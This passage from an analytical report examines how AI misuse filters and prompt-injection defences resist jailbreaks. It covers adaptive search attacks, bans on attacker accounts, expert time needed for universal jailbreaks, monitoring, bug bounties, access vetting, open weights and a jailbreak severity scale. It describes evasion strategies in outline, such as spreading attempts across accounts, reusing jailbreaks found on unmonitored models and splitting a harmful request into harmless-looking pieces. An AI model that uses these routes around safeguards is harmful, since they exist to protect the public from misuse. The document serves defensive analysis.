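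How well a filter holds up also depends on how much feedback attackers get. The search program in AgentDojo received a confidence score after each change, whereas a commercial filter normally reveals only whether it blocked the request. Anthropic's public test was somewhere in between. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, but not how close a blocked request had come to getting through.

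The remaining factor is the quality of the filters themselves, which nobody has compared fairly. A fair comparison would use the same attackers, budget and goal, with both kinds of filter set to block an equal share of harmless requests. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to think that Anthropic's filters are considerably stronger than the four small ones, but not to estimate by how much.

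### Do real attackers have the same advantages?

A common objection to adaptive tests is that researchers have access and budgets that real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues accept that this is true of their tests. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the computing power required. Their trained attacker made 160 attempts for each request it practised on, and used a model that had no safety training and is not available to the public.

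The objection is weak for the small filters. Half of the successful searches against PIGuard took 46 attempts or fewer, which almost anybody could manage. Attackers can also get confidence scores from three of the four filters, because anyone can download those three and run them privately. Knowing how a defence works helped the search but was not essential. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

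The competition is even harder to dismiss, because participants weren't told which defences they might face and wrote their attacks by hand on a web page. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, which attackers using prompt injection often can't do. Someone who plants instructions in a stranger's inbox, for example, usually can't see how the agent responds. But if the stranger uses a popular agent, the attacker can open an account and practise on the same one.

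The objection is much stronger for filters that take hundreds of thousands of attempts to break. Anthropic points out that its public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. A criminal has no grader, and could check instructions for a chemical weapon only by trying to follow them. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could investigate users who kept setting them off and patch the weaknesses those users found. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an automated attack can succeed against deployed filters, but that it takes hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which the filters flag. An ordinary user whose queries were flagged that often would probably lose the account long before the attack succeeded.

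On the other hand, real attackers have some advantages that contestants don't. They have more than seven days, and in Anthropic's test all the complete successes came in the last two days. They can spread their attempts over many accounts and share a working jailbreak with people who could never have found it themselves. The contestants' methods went straight to the developer, but real attackers don't have to report theirs, so a jailbreak may stay in use for months.

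Some also need very little, as the Amazon researchers showed when they got past Fable 5's safeguards with an everyday programming request.

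## Making attacks costly when they cannot all be stopped

Developers who expect some jailbreaks to succeed can still make them hard to find, limit how much each one unlocks and try to notice them quickly. In a 2025 report on stricter protections for its models, Anthropic said it aimed to make them "harder to use for catastrophic harm", a more modest goal than making such use impossible. A developer with this goal needs to know how much time, effort and money an attacker needs to get a useful answer, which depends only partly on the attack success rate.

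### What a ban costs the attacker

Suppose that each attempt at a forbidden request succeeds with probability p = 0.001, and that after a failed attempt the developer bans the account with probability b = 0.05. Most attempts fail without a ban and leave the attacker no worse off. Only successes and bans decide what happens to the account, so the chance that it succeeds before its ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)·b) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

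About 2% of accounts succeed, so the attacker needs about 51 on average, and about 150 for a 95% chance of success. The bans force the attacker to keep opening new accounts, but the attack still takes 1,000 attempts on average. If an account costs a dollar, the bans add about $50 to the price of the attack. If opening one requires a verified identity that costs $200 to fake or buy, they add about $10,000.

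The average number of accounts is 1 + b·(1 − p)/p, which gives the following for some other invented cases:

| Case | Success per attempt | Chance of a ban after a failure | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 5% | 51 |
| Developer bans ten times as readily | 0.1% | 50% | about 500 |
| Filter is ten times harder to get past | 0.01% | 5% | about 500 |
| Attacker arrives with a technique that works half the time | 50% | 5% | about 1 |

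Banning accounts ten times as readily makes an attacker lose about as many accounts as a filter that is ten times better. But neither helps much against someone who already has a working technique. An attacker can develop one on an unmonitored model, since attacks found on one model often work on others, or get one from somebody else. If one person uses up 51 accounts finding a technique and posts it online, everyone who reads it can start with a single account.

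The same arithmetic explains why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones. Suppose a weapons project requires answers to 20 forbidden questions. If the attacker has to find a new jailbreak for each question, the project requires about 1,020 accounts. If the first jailbreak also works half the time on the other 19 questions, those questions together require about one more account, and the total is about 52.

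A developer can't simply ban everyone who sets off the filter, because harmless users do too. The last version of Anthropic's filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, someone who sends 10,000 harmless requests in a year would set off the filter about five times. They would have a 22% chance of losing their account within the year if each refusal carried a 5% chance of a ban, and a 92% chance if each carried a 50% chance.

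### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the cost of an attack in the working time of its own experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025, compares two leading models whose releases were six months apart. Davies gives two further comparisons. All the times are for finding a universal jailbreak:

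| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| The model (the later one took longer) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| The topic, on the same model (biological misuse took longer than other harmful content) | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| The company, for recent models | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measured a large loss of accuracy when they disguised science questions. The best techniques apparently get past the filters without confusing the model.

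The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is real progress, but the two times are not fully comparable, because the experts used an already public attack on the earlier model and had to invent one for the later model. If someone had published the new attack, the next person might have needed only minutes. Seven hours is therefore closer to the time needed for the first success than to the time needed for each one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, but a novice could also copy a published attack.

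The extra time seems to come from developers' work on safeguards rather than from models getting smarter. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language or code that a weaker filter doesn't. Developers have concentrated on biological misuse, where there are fewer harmless uses to protect. Protection can also be uneven within a single category of misuse, and AISI got answers to some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

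A more recent AISI test suggests that protection against cyberattacks has improved too. According to The Decoder, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

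Other testers measure the cost in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July 2026 test by the research organisation FAR.AI of how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards could improve a lot without inventing new defences.

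This large difference matters because attackers can choose which model to attack. Someone who wants help that any of the four could give will go to the one that costs $300 to break. The safeguards that cost more to break then only block access to capabilities that the cheaper-to-break models lack.

Davies calls expert time a rough metric. It does not include the accounts an attacker would lose, since testers who work with the developer presumably don't have to worry about bans. It also depends on who the experts are and what they tried before. Seven hours is less than one person's working day, and a state or criminal group could easily put in that time if it could find somebody with the right skills. Davies adds that his own team's attacks have become more sophisticated each time the defences improved, and he expects this to continue.

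### Monitoring across many requests

A developer can distinguish attackers from ordinary users much better by counting how often each account sets off the filter than by looking at one blocked request. Suppose a harmless user sends 1,000 requests a month and the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, each independently. The filter will block this user once every two months on average, and only about one such user in 6,000 will reach five blocks in a month. An attacker whose attempts keep setting off the filter will reach five blocks almost at once.

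If the developer closes accounts at the fifth block, and the filter blocks every failed attempt, each account gives the attacker five tries. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the attack takes about 200 accounts instead of 51. This rule is also far better for harmless users than a random ban after each block. The automated attack that AISI tested on deployed filters took hundreds of thousands of queries, so it would use up thousands of accounts even if only one query in a hundred led to a ban.

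These numbers are too optimistic in one respect, because blocks of harmless requests are not independent. They cluster on people whose work resembles misuse. A toxicologist or a security tester could reach five blocks in a morning, and people like them might make up most of the accounts on the list. Someone has to review those accounts, or the developer will drive away the experts it most wants to keep. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, so the developer has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker, for example from payment details or similarities in the prompts.

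Monitoring can also catch attacks that succeeded. Since nobody is waiting for the result, the developer can recheck old conversations with a larger and slower model than would be practical as a filter. It can also look for the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues describe, where each request is harmless but the collection is dangerous. Finding a jailbreak quickly limits how many people get an answer from it, though it can't take back the answers already given. If a hundred people a day use a shared jailbreak, finding and blocking it after one day instead of thirty prevents 2,900 uses.

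All this requires the developer to store what its customers write. Anthropic stores Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, which is long enough to notice a burst of attempts, but an attacker who asks for one piece of a project every two months would never have two pieces on file at once. Longer storage would catch more of these attacks but reduce customers' privacy. Customers send models confidential code, medical questions and legal documents, and anything a company stores can leak or end up in court. A developer could reduce the risk by deleting the text and keeping only a count of each account's blocked requests, but then it couldn't tell when twelve harmless-looking requests add up to ransomware.

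### Paying for reports

Developers also pay outsiders to find and report jailbreaks, a practice software companies call a bug bounty. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for such reports, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks for cyberattacks. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The company wants to find and fix major jailbreaks before criminals can use them.

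A bounty works only if the finder would rather have the prize than keep the technique. Most researchers probably would, since they can't legally sell it and reporting it builds their reputation. Criminals don't have these reasons to report, and a developer never learns how many techniques people are keeping to themselves. Besides the prizes, the developer has to pay staff to reproduce each report and judge its severity, and most reports will concern something minor. Bounties also conflict with account bans, because a researcher looking for jailbreaks behaves just like an attacker. The developer has to exempt registered researchers from bans or risk losing their reports.

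Part of the search for jailbreaks can be automated. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, about as much computing as 4,000 of those chips could do in a week. It planned to keep searching while the model was in use, and to reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks. Few attackers could afford a search that large, but they don't need to repeat it if they have a better method. Böhme and Falk's results on software also suggest that each further discovery will take OpenAI more computing than the last.

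### Restricting access to people the developer has checked

When an attacker and a defender send the same request, the developer can tell them apart only by finding out who is asking. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Prohibited" requests, such as those for ransomware or for help sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders, and Fable 5's filters should block them for everyone. "High-risk dual use" covers work that security professionals do every day with their clients' permission, such as breaking into a network to test it. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and "benign" includes debugging and installing updates.

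Whether a high-risk request is legitimate or criminal depends only on who is doing the work and who authorised it. Anthropic says it will block these requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. It offers Mythos 5 to selected organisations instead. OpenAI likewise reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities of GPT-5.6 for defenders it trusts.

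Vetting would make the accounts in the earlier example very hard to get. An attacker who needs 51 accounts, each belonging to a real security company, will probably give up. But a vetted account is also worth more to a thief. Someone who steals a Mythos 5 user's password, or bribes an employee, has less need for a jailbreak because the model has fewer safeguards to get past, so the developer still has to monitor its trusted customers.

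This measure mostly burdens people who fail to qualify. A bank can fill in forms and wait for approval, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library may have no organisation to vouch for them, and attackers look for flaws in that library too. Checking nationality or employment also takes time and staff, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

The border between the high-risk and low-risk categories also moves. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, and to allow it to find the rest. Whenever a competitor's model catches up, some blocked requests should be allowed, so Anthropic has to keep testing its competitors' models to know where the border is.

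### Downloaded weights and training data

None of these measures work on an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Users run the model on their own computers, so the developer has no conversations to monitor or accounts to ban. AISI adds that users can switch off any separate filter and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Developers also can't fix a jailbreak in copies that people have already downloaded.

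One safeguard can remain in place wherever a model's weights are run. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and a jailbreak cannot draw it out. Moonshot, a Chinese company, took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In 2025, AISI reported early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning harmful abilities without losing harmless ones, but considered it unclear how precise and effective the technique can be in practice.

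It will probably work better for some topics than for others. Few customers need a model to know how to make a nerve agent, but attack and defence overlap much more in computer security, and a model that has never learned how people exploit a flaw will probably be worse at spotting one in a customer's code. Unlike a filter, the gap affects every user, so a developer can't restore the knowledge just for a hospital's security team. A determined user can also try to put the knowledge back by training the model further or giving it the missing documents.

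Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models stay useful. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, an ability that a company guards today will be available without monitoring in about half a year.

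AISI still thinks the delay is worthwhile. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. During that time, software companies can use the guarded model to find and fix flaws in their products, and governments can prepare. The value of the delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders act. A few months may be enough to update a web browser, but probably not the control system of a water plant.

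### Grading the jailbreaks that remain

If a developer aims for attacks that are costly and narrow, it needs some way to say which successes are serious. The Fable 5 suspension showed what happens without one, since Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the same jailbreak was minor. On the day the government lifted its controls, Anthropic proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four questions, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

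- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up the scores on the four questions to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed one very dangerous flaw or if several jailbreaks work together. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is already using to cripple a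 power grid, Anthropic has promised to start working on temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

A score of zero for capability gain is enough to end the assessment at CJS-0. That score depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

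This is a sensible way to measure harm, but it favours the company that proposed it. Anthropic had found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would put the capability gain at or near zero. Under the draft, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks might have counted as a piece of information. A government official could reply that the important question was what else the technique might have unlocked. The draft covers this under breadth, but nobody would assess breadth if the capability gain was scored at zero. It would help if somebody other than the developer did the scoring.

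Discoverability is also hard to score, because others may have found a technique without telling the developer, who knows only about the person who reported it. A technique scores zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it secret, but that score can rise suddenly if the technique leaks.

The scale covers only cyberattacks and grades jailbreaks one at a time, so it can't replace a residual rate. A developer could have a hundred open jailbreaks at CJS-1, when an attacker needs only one, or a single jailbreak at CJS-3 that takes an expert a month to use. An outsider would learn much more from the rate and the severity together than from either alone.

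### Is 99% a failing grade?

Many security specialists dislike accepting that some attacks will succeed. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 resisted 89% of prompt injection attacks with safeguards and 71% without. In May 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about attacks on language models for years, called one attack in ten getting through "really bad" and added that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade".

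The standard comes from weaknesses that programmers know how to remove completely. In one classic attack on websites, the attacker enters database commands into a form, and a properly written program will never run them. Because a full fix exists, a program that stopped only 99% of such attempts would be unacceptable. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 of them.

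Willison was writing about prompt injection, where the case for his standard is strongest. If someone hides instructions in emails to 1,000 people and the defence stops 99% of them, the attack will still reach about ten people, and each may lose private data at once. The attacker doesn't need an account with the developer, so bans and identity checks don't make the attack harder. The attacker also doesn't need to ask a follow-up question, and monitoring often comes too late to help.

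Misuse filters face a different attacker, a customer who usually needs many good answers. Anthropic combines several safeguards, an approach engineers call defence in depth. It argues that no single safeguard is perfect but that together they make Fable 5 very difficult to misuse. An attacker has to get past the trained refusals and the filters, then avoid the monitoring long enough to finish. The company expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, but it believes the attacks it most fears will be rare and expensive.

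How well this works depends on whether the layers fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all of them, but adding layers hardly helps if a single disguise gets past all three. Real systems are somewhere in between, and an attacker who adapts will look for disguises that work on every layer. AISI's universal jailbreaks show that experts can find them in hours, but those tests did not measure whether monitoring would have stopped the experts before they finished or detected them soon after.

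Willison is also less strict than the slogan suggests. In June 2026 he agreed with Katie Moussouris that it was absurd to treat "fix this code" as a dangerous jailbreak, and worried that officials would ban any model that can help people secure their software. So he does not think every bypass should take a model off the market. The two sides mostly agree that some bypasses will remain, but disagree about how much a developer should allow a model to do while they exist.

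That depends on the damage a leak can cause. If N people try to misuse a model in a year, each succeeds with probability q, and a success does damage H on average, the expected damage is

N · q · H.

If each successful jailbreak of a new model can do ten times as much harm, the model's safeguards must be ten times harder to get past to keep the expected damage the same. A rate of successful jailbreaks that was acceptable for one model can therefore be too high for the next, even if the filters are no worse.

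Anthropic seems to have reached this conclusion about its own filters in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. In the same essay, Amodei separately announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

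The pause supports part of each view. Willison's side can point out that the company that most publicly defends layered protection found its own layers inadequate after years of work. But Anthropic did not adopt a standard of zero. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero but can make them very small with the right choices. Anthropic is holding back new models until its filters match what those models can do, which is how defence in depth should work. Outsiders can check whether the filters are adequate only if Anthropic publishes the standard and the results, preferably before it resumes releases.

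Holding a model back sacrifices more than any other measure in this section, since the developer loses sales and its customers lose the model's legitimate uses. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Investors did not seem to object, as the share price rose about 7% after the announcement.

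The benefit of making attacks harder depends partly on other companies, because attackers can switch if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters. If the gap AISI measured in cyber abilities holds, Anthropic has only months to improve its filters before people can download a model about as capable as the ones it is holding back.
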